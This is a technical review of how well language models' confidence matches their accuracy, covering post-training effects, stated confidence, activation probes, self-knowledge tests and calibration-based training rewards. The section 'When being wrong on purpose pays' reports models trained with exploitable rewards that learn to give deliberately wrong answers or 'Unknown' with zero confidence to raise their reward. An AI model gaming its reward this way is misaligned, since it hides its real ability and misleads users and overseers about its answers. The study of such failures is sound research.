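Developers turn a base model into a commercial assistant through further training. Instruction tuning teaches the model to imitate good replies to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, then rewards the kinds of replies people prefer. A base model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, but RLHF encourages the model to put most of its probability on whichever reply earns the highest reward.

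When Kadavath and colleagues tested RLHF versions of their models, calibration looked very poor. They largely repaired it on three tests by applying a single temperature of 2.5 to the probabilities. With two options, this divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, so a probability of 99% falls to about 86%, but the order of the options stays the same. The success of such a simple correction suggests that RLHF had mostly made the models' probabilities too extreme in these tests, although the researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature cannot undo.

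Later results were less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, but that further training made its calibration significantly worse. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried a temperature correction on ChatGPT. They measured the model's confidence as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. Even with a temperature fitted to each test, calibration error fell only from 0.256 to 0.180 on science exam questions and from 0.451 to 0.317 on TruthfulQA. This was a harder test of the method than Anthropic's, because shares of ten samples are much coarser than token probabilities.

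RLHF may not be the main cause of the damage to calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reported that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration and that RLHF then added little further harm. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a 2026 preprint by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. It also tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's.

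Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error by 0.131. Using the chat template raised the error by another 0.027. The increase varied greatly between models. With both changes, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. Because the experiment compared finished models, it could not separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF.

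Base models are also poorly calibrated on some tasks. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) found that most of the 16 pre-trained models they tested were overconfident about facts that link one thing to another. The best-calibrated confidence scores accounted for how a model's judgment changed when the researchers reworded a statement. Post-training can make models more sensitive to rewording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version.

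Testing practices may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who train for high benchmark scores encourage guessing.

### Asking for a number in words

Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so researchers also ask models to write out their confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to do this on arithmetic. They used its accuracy on each type of problem as the confidence label for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 solved 30% of a certain kind of addition, all its answers to those problems were labeled 30%. The method is crude in that an easy problem such as 10 × 10 could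 get a low label because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

GPT-3's ability to state its confidence carried over only partly to new kinds of problems. After training it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, the researchers tested it on problems with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and on multiplication and division. On the problems with several right answers, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for always giving the one confidence level that scored best on the training set. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant's 0.153 and worse than the 0.104 for the probability GPT-3 had assigned to its own answer.

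Tian and colleagues showed a year later that assistants could give useful confidence estimates without special training. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and a Llama 2 model factual questions, and compared stated confidence with self-agreement across ten samples. The best method asked for several guesses with a probability for each, then took the most probable guess as the answer. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.256 for self-agreement, 0.234 for stated confidence with one guess, and 0.065 for stated confidence with four guesses.

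The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely than self-agreement did, but it was little better at ranking the answers. To test ranking, Tian and colleagues measured average accuracy as a system answers a growing share of questions, starting with those it is most confident about. On the science questions, ChatGPT scored 0.752 using self-agreement and 0.763 when it stated its confidence in each of four guesses. On trivia, Claude 1 scored 0.915 using self-agreement but only 0.839 when it stated its confidence in a single guess.

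Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggested that models might be copying how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 was the best of the five models they tested, but its average AUROC across eight sets of questions was only 0.627.

When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was useless for finding the mistakes.

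Sampling worked better in the same study. With GPT-3.5, agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.730 over five datasets, compared with 0.564 for confidence stated once after reasoning. On GSM8K the figures were 0.927 and 0.548. The advantage was smaller on professional law questions, where agreement reached 0.656. These models are several generations old, but many newer ones still tend to state high confidence.

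### How well newer models do

The 2026 measurements come from preprints and vary widely between models and kinds of question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The questions involved spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known texts, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

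Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on its reasoning setting, and did worst at the lowest. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was among the newest models.

A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence is calibrated, so it helps to compare a model's score with that of a constant forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and if it had always stated 82.7% confidence, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, and lower is better, so its confidence did distinguish some right answers from wrong ones.

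One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105. The same calculation gives 0.208 for a constant forecast, so the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. One volunteer is too few for a general comparison with people. Part of the task is also easy, because a question about a kiosk in Madrid is recognizable as one to doubt.

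Declining to answer was a poor sign of doubt in this test. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models on the questions about texts, and most of these refusals cited copyright. The Claude and Gemini 3 models almost never refused and stated low confidence instead. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests models on unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

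Calibration is much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting faulty questions and answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to 43% and lowered its calibration error from 45% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 39% to 47%, and its calibration error fell from 40% to 32%. Mistakes in the test therefore caused some of the apparent overconfidence, since a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the reference answer is wrong, but most of the calibration error remained after the corrections.

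Calibration errors were smaller when models had to fill gaps in proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reported average errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The error at the highest confidence level matters more for deciding which answers to accept. It was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini, so GPT-5.2's highest confidence ratings were the most reliable.

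*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, was overconfident when it had to find answers in supplied evidence. Nearly all of its answers came with a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98, but only 83% were right in one condition and 81% in the other, where the useful evidence was buried. A system that accepted every answer with a confidence of 90 or more would have let through almost all the errors. Confidence scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more.

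The stated confidence of small open models also clusters at high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three such models ten times on each of a set of training problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers. Rewarding calibration during training can reduce the calibration error, but the clustering tends to persist.

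The same model's stated confidence can be more informative on one task than on another. In a small exploratory test, *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy moderately well on 24 numerical questions. On 12 factual questions, the model gave a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other, but the automatic marker accepted only eight. The marker rejected at least one answer only because it included a middle initial. The test is too small to rank models, but a confidence threshold that works on one set of questions needs checking on another.

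### Why a model may approve its own mistake

A model's check of its own answers is useful only if it rejects wrong answers much more often than right ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and approves 95% of its right answers. If it also approves 60% of its wrong ones, an approved answer is right only about 79% of the time. If it approves only 20% of its wrong answers, the figure rises to about 92%.

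A model that has learned something false will judge the false answer correct, because it checks the answer with the same knowledge it used to write it. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that P(True) did worse on errors that appeared in every sample than on errors that varied. An error caused by random sampling is easier to catch, because the model may reason correctly when it checks the answer.

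Self-evaluation is also subject to a selection effect, because a model tends to write answers that it finds plausible. Its mistakes are therefore often close calls by its own standards. Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge each other's samples and found that samples from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model was judging. This shows that a capable model's errors are harder to detect. It does not prove that a model favours its own work, because smaller models also make cruder mistakes. Larger models were better judges, including of their own samples.

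Chat formatting can also raise a model's confidence in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed assistants each of the four options to a question, once as the assistant's own earlier reply and once in the user's message, and asked how likely the option was to be right. Confidence was higher when the option appeared as the assistant's reply, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for ratings in words. The model would not have chosen most of these options, so presenting them as its own replies was enough to raise its confidence.

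The researchers suggest moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence estimate. This lowered average calibration error by 0.098 for P(True) and by more for the other two methods. However, three of the four options were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would tend to improve calibration in this test. The improvement therefore does not show that the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

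Xiong and colleagues tried a similar idea in 2023, asking the model about an answer in a separate chat. Of the prompting methods they compared on GPT-4, this improved most consistently on asking for a confidence score, but it still ranked right answers above wrong ones unreliably. A fresh chat can remove the earlier reasoning and the label marking the answer as the assistant's, but if the model got 84 because it misunderstands the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again.

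## Whether a model knows something about itself that others cannot see

A model that checks its own answer with the same knowledge that produced it has no obvious advantage over another model checking that answer. It would have an advantage if it could use information from its own internal state that an outside observer could not, such as whether it had recalled a fact or guessed. Researchers call this privileged access.

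A model's accurate forecast of its own performance does not establish privileged access. A model may correctly predict that it will get the capital of France right and the population of a French village in 1840 wrong. But anyone familiar with language models could predict the same, because the first question is easy for nearly every model and the second is hard. The P(IK) scores of 2022 were ambiguous in the same way, since only a small part of the effect was specific to the model.

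The preprint *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test. Researchers record how a target model behaves, then train both the target and a second model to predict that behaviour from the same records. If the target has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this criterion to Binder and colleagues and also describes a stricter one from Song and colleagues, which requires a model's predictions about itself to be more reliable than those of any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. The stricter criterion suits the problem of deciding which answers to trust, because a developer who can get equally good estimates from another model with the same computation gains nothing by asking the model that wrote the answer.

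### Reading correctness from activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. To build one, researchers have the model answer a set of questions, grade its responses against reference answers, and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit the classifier to predict which answers were right, leaving the language model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

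Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on four small open models and found that the probes' performance depended heavily on which token's activations they used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the activations at "Hartford" are the most informative. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, a probe at the answer token had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for P(True) and 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities. On maths questions the three figures were 0.92, 0.60 and 0.71. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, still reached 0.76 on trivia.

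The probes had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike P(True), they were trained on marked answers from the same dataset. When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different dataset, it rarely did better than the token probabilities, which need no training. Probes transferred best between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong. The running example, with six samples for 84 and three for 96, would belong to one of those groups. But a majority vote is bound to fail where the most common answer is wrong, so almost any other rule would look good there. The researchers also formed the groups using reference answers, which a live system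 doesn't have, and the activations were only a limited substitute. Across four models, a probe identified questions that would produce many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that would mostly produce the same wrong answer.

Models that reason at length produce several intermediate answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six such models into chunks at words like "wait" and "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark the intermediate answer in each chunk as right or wrong, then trained probes to predict this from the model's activations at the chunk's last token. On maths and logic questions like those in the training set, most probes had an AUROC above 0.7, although one scored 0.67 on logic questions. The calibration error was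 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

A probe trained on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model could predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk of reasoning and 79% accurate at the end. Stopping a model's reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy, so the models had kept reasoning after their activations already indicated a right answer.

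The limits on transfer were similar to those Orgad and colleagues found. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, a harder set of maths problems, but 0.56 on logic questions. On AIME problems, probes trained on other datasets had calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31.

A probe trained to detect whether an answer is correct may instead detect whether the model judges it correct. The two usually coincide, so *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examined the cases where they conflict. In tests on a new subject area, when a wrong answer that the model judged correct was compared with a right answer that it judged wrong, the wrong answer scored higher with a probability of 0.57 to 0.87.

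Orgad's group and Zhang's group used probes to show that a model's activations carry information about whether its answers are correct. Neither group tested whether another model's activations would have predicted the same successes, so their results don't show that this information is private to the model.

### Exchanging the predictor

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the comparison between models in *Generalized Correctness Models*, a peer-reviewed conference paper. They had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answer MMLU exam questions at length and marked the replies. They then trained each model on around 10,000 marked examples to predict whether its own answers and the other model's were correct, and tested the predictions on about 3,500 more. In one version the predictor was given only the question, and in the other it was also given the answer.

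| Predictor | Model being predicted | AUROC, question only | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, especially when it could see the answers. A judge that knows the right answer can recognize a wrong one without any insight into the model that wrote it, and Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to its greater knowledge of the subject matter. Qwen answered 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

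The question-only version removes most of that benefit. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%, but always predicting that Llama would be right would score about 78%. AUROC is more informative, and the results are compatible with a small private signal. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's when the two predicted Qwen's correctness and only 0.006 higher when they predicted Llama's, as one would expect if each model had a slight advantage in predicting itself. With the answers shown, however, the pattern reversed, and Qwen led by 0.054 when they predicted Qwen and by 0.087 when they predicted Llama.

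Training might have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also asked five smaller models to judge their own and one another's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.794 on its own answers to 0.844. Gemma3-4B also scored lowest on its own answers, at 0.587, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.822 on them.

### Where the models' results differ

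These comparisons might miss a private signal because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In the preprint *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model the same questions and saved its activations at the end of the question, before it answered. For example, to predict whether Llama would be right, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on those of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison and search. They trained all the probes on the same labels, which recorded whether Llama's answer was right.

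On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe beat the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models, so they may simply represent questions better. On the maths sets, no model had an advantage.

Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Suppose a probe on Gemma's activations predicted perfectly whether Gemma would succeed but had no information about Llama. At 80% agreement, its predictions would still be right for Llama 80% of the time. They would be wrong on all of the other 20%, where only one model is right. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again, without retraining them, on only the questions where the two models' results differed.

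On this disagreement subset, self-probes beat the best outside probes in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, with a gap of about 5%. On the two maths datasets, outside probes did as well as self-probes or better. One plausible reason is that which facts a model has memorized depends on its training, whereas a maths problem's difficulty depends mostly on the problem itself. The gap on the factual datasets was near zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a memory.

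The 5% is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the self-probe closes, not a difference in AUROC. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model added to the comparison, the statistically significant gaps on two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotPotQA, were 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. On the third factual dataset, only Llama's gap remained significant.

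For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's AUROC was 0.034 higher than the best outside probe's. That gap is 6.8% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1.0, which implies an AUROC of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the outside probe. The same calculation puts Llama's self-probe close to 0.50, or chance. Using the best layer instead of an average widened Gemma's gap to 0.081, but the signal was still weak on the questions where it would be most useful.

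Part of the gap may also come from how the subset was built. If an outside probe relies on its own model's chances of success, agreement between the models makes it more accurate on the full test set, but the same information makes it less accurate on the disagreement subset. The self-probe can therefore score higher there partly because the outside probe is at a disadvantage. The gap would still be evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, but its size does not measure how much a model knows about itself.

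Much of what the probes detected was familiarity with the topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's activations for that text. On the factual datasets, the new probes recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. On MATH they recovered 76%, perhaps because words like "eigenvalue" indicate a hard problem. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, they did no better than chance.

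The maths result applies only to forecasts made before the model starts work. Zhang's group trained probes on activations from during the reasoning, when a model might have private information about a step it has just taken. Nobody in these studies compared those activations with another model's. The GSM1K result is also based on only 142 to 216 questions for each pair of models.

### Anticipating one's own answers

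Researchers have also tested whether models can predict their own behavior, correct or not. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own replies to hypothetical prompts, and these models did better than other models trained to predict those replies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to this evidence. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and no model is more similar to the target than the target itself. The advantage could therefore come from having the same learned concepts, without the model monitoring its own processing.

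Newer results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* reports that neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour any better than the other model did after the same training. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour on other inputs more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

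In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models could act on self-knowledge, without asking them to report it or training them for the task. In the Delegate Game, a model could either answer a question or give it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. A model with good self-knowledge should give away the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on an earlier test, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and question length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

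Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the choice well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets. Models often relied on misleading cues. For instance, several passed on more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those questions.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict the particular answer it would give. The model sees a question from the earlier test but not its own reply, is told that the reply was wrong, and has to choose a different answer. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Any change of wording can alter a model's answer, so for comparison Ackerman also used a neutral prompt in which the model was told that its reply had been lost in transmission. Many recent models switched answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best made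 only about half the extra switches that perfect self-prediction would produce.

Some models could have switched more often by adding randomness or picking implausible options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave results on both question sets that these strategies could not explain. However, neither game included an outside model, which might also have guessed the first answer because different models often favour the same option. Success in these games therefore does not establish privileged access.

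### Choosing an outside judge

If a model has no useful private signal, a developer can choose the best available judge, whichever model wrote the answer. The judge can also learn from other models' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B model on graded MMLU answers from eight models, including itself. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of judges trained on a single model's answers. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness better than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835).

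Information about the author still helped the judge. When the judge saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the author's name during training lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. But an outsider can learn a model's strengths and weaknesses from its past results, without access to its activations.

The judge also worked on Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers it had never seen, with an AUROC of 0.876. It transferred less well to new questions. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a judge trained on that dataset, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

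An outside judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges, and if it also arrives at 84, it will approve that answer. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the benefit came largely from judges that were more knowledgeable than the models they judged, and the developer of the most capable model has no such judge. For factual questions, that developer might gain a little from probing the model's own activations, if the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found also holds in much larger models.

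## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Probes and outside judges estimate a model's chances of being right without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to state a probability that matches its accuracy. In 2022, Lin and colleagues did this for arithmetic by training GPT-3 to imitate confidence labels. Newer methods build calibration into the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. In this training, the model tries solutions, and those that earn higher rewards become more likely.

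### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

The standard version is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to each training question, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

"I don't know" therefore earns 0, while a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p. A model that maximizes this reward should always guess, even when p is 0.01. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that many benchmarks create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes GPQA, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam among them.

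The reward also ignores any confidence the model states. A right answer gets a reward of 1 whether the stated confidence is 20% or 100%, so training does not correct that confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 63.0% of the time, and its calibration error of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 were what it would have scored by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

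Penalizing wrong answers would discourage guessing. In a scheme from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than t. This is the abstention rule of Terven and colleagues with every score divided by 1 − t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. But training with this single threshold only teaches the model to judge whether p is above 0.75, and gives it no incentive to distinguish 0.8 from 0.99.

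### Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence together

Damani and colleagues added a Brier score to the usual reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r = a − (q − a)².

A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². In the running example, answering 96 with a confidence of 0.3 would score 0.51. Answering 84 would score −0.36 with a confidence of 0.6, but only −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1.

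If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If p = 0.7, the model's average reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.5 and 0.40 for stating 1. The average reward for stating q = p is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

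RLCR doesn't stop a model from guessing. If an answer has a 0.1 chance of being correct and the model states that confidence, the average reward is 0.01, slightly more than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence. Unlike in RLVR, the answer comes with a stated confidence, which a system can use to withhold the guess.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. In the preprint *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues analyse a family of rewards that average over many abstention thresholds. Suppose we draw the threshold τ in Terven's rule at random between 0 and 1, and count the model's answer only if q is greater than τ. A right answer then earns q − q²/2 on average and a wrong one loses q²/2. Doubling these scores gives exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR in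 effect trains a model for every threshold at once.

### When being wrong on purpose pays

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. But a proper scoring rule alone is a bad reward for a model that also chooses the answer. Under the Brier score, for example, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

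Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model once with only the Brier score and once with only the logarithmic score. Both times, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every test. A model trained only for correctness solved 95% of the easy problems in one of the maths sets.

Adding a reward for right answers helps only if it is large enough compared with the confidence penalty. Doubling the Brier penalty, for example, gives an honest answer an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5. On those questions, the model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score and a reward of 1 for a right answer, the same happens when p is below about 0.65.

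The model exploited the doubled Brier penalty mostly on hard questions. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone. Some models trained with exploitable rewards learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one maths set but hardly changed on another, so training with an exploitable reward does not always teach a model to exploit it.

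The RLCR reward avoids this incentive, and in the same tests, models trained with it stayed within about 2.2 percentage points of the accuracy reached by correctness-only training. But another reward that in theory gives models no reason to answer wrongly reduced accuracy on the easy problems of one maths set from 53% to 33%.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering maths, science, trivia and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

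| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

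RLCR had almost the same accuracy as RLVR on HotpotQA and much lower calibration error. It also did slightly better than the classifier without needing a second large model. The RLVR model's average probability for its answer tokens ranked HotpotQA answers a little better still, with an AUROC of 0.72, but had a calibration error of 0.36.

The classifier did better in a second experiment, on maths. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10 on similar problems, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. RLCR reached 0.78 only after preliminary training on 500 uncertainty analyses written with the help of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. That preliminary training also lowered accuracy on non-maths tests from 50.9% to 43.8%.

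The improvement came more from the reward than from the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, but cut the length of its responses by more than half.

A model's confidence in competing answers should also be consistent. If at most one of 84, 96 and 72 can be right, the probabilities the model gives them should total no more than 1. To test this, Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. For RLCR, the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tests, so the model could be highly confident in contradictory answers.

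Puri, Damani and colleagues train a model to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence, in the preprint *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026). In a medical example, the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. A format rule keeps the confidences' sum at or below 1 when only one answer can be right. On questions with missing paragraphs, the lists contained the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three separate samples from an RLCR model, and used about a third as many tokens. On medical diagnoses, however, the first answer on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer.

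### Stated confidence collapses onto a few values

RLCR can learn only from confidence values the model actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that small reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 0.5 before this training. If a model writes "0.3" 1% of the time and training draws eight samples per question, the value appears on only about 8% of questions. On the rest, the reward gives no evidence that 0.3 would have been better than 0.9.

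Wang and colleagues show that the average push towards or away from a value is proportional to the model's probability of writing it. If one value has a probability of 1 − ε, the pushes on all values add up to at most 2ε. A model that almost always writes 0.9 is therefore very slow to learn to write anything else, even where 0.9 is badly wrong.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model had shifted probability among a few confidence values it used often, which corrected its average confidence without better separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

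Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question with a 30% success rate, right responses get 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each target value. It learns to state the target confidence for every response, but imitates the reasoning only of the right ones.

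This preparation cut RLCR's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and raised accuracy by almost two percentage points on both. It also improved calibration and ranking for four other training methods. It did not replace reinforcement learning, because CalibSFT alone lowered the model's AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

### Reading confidence from two reserved tokens

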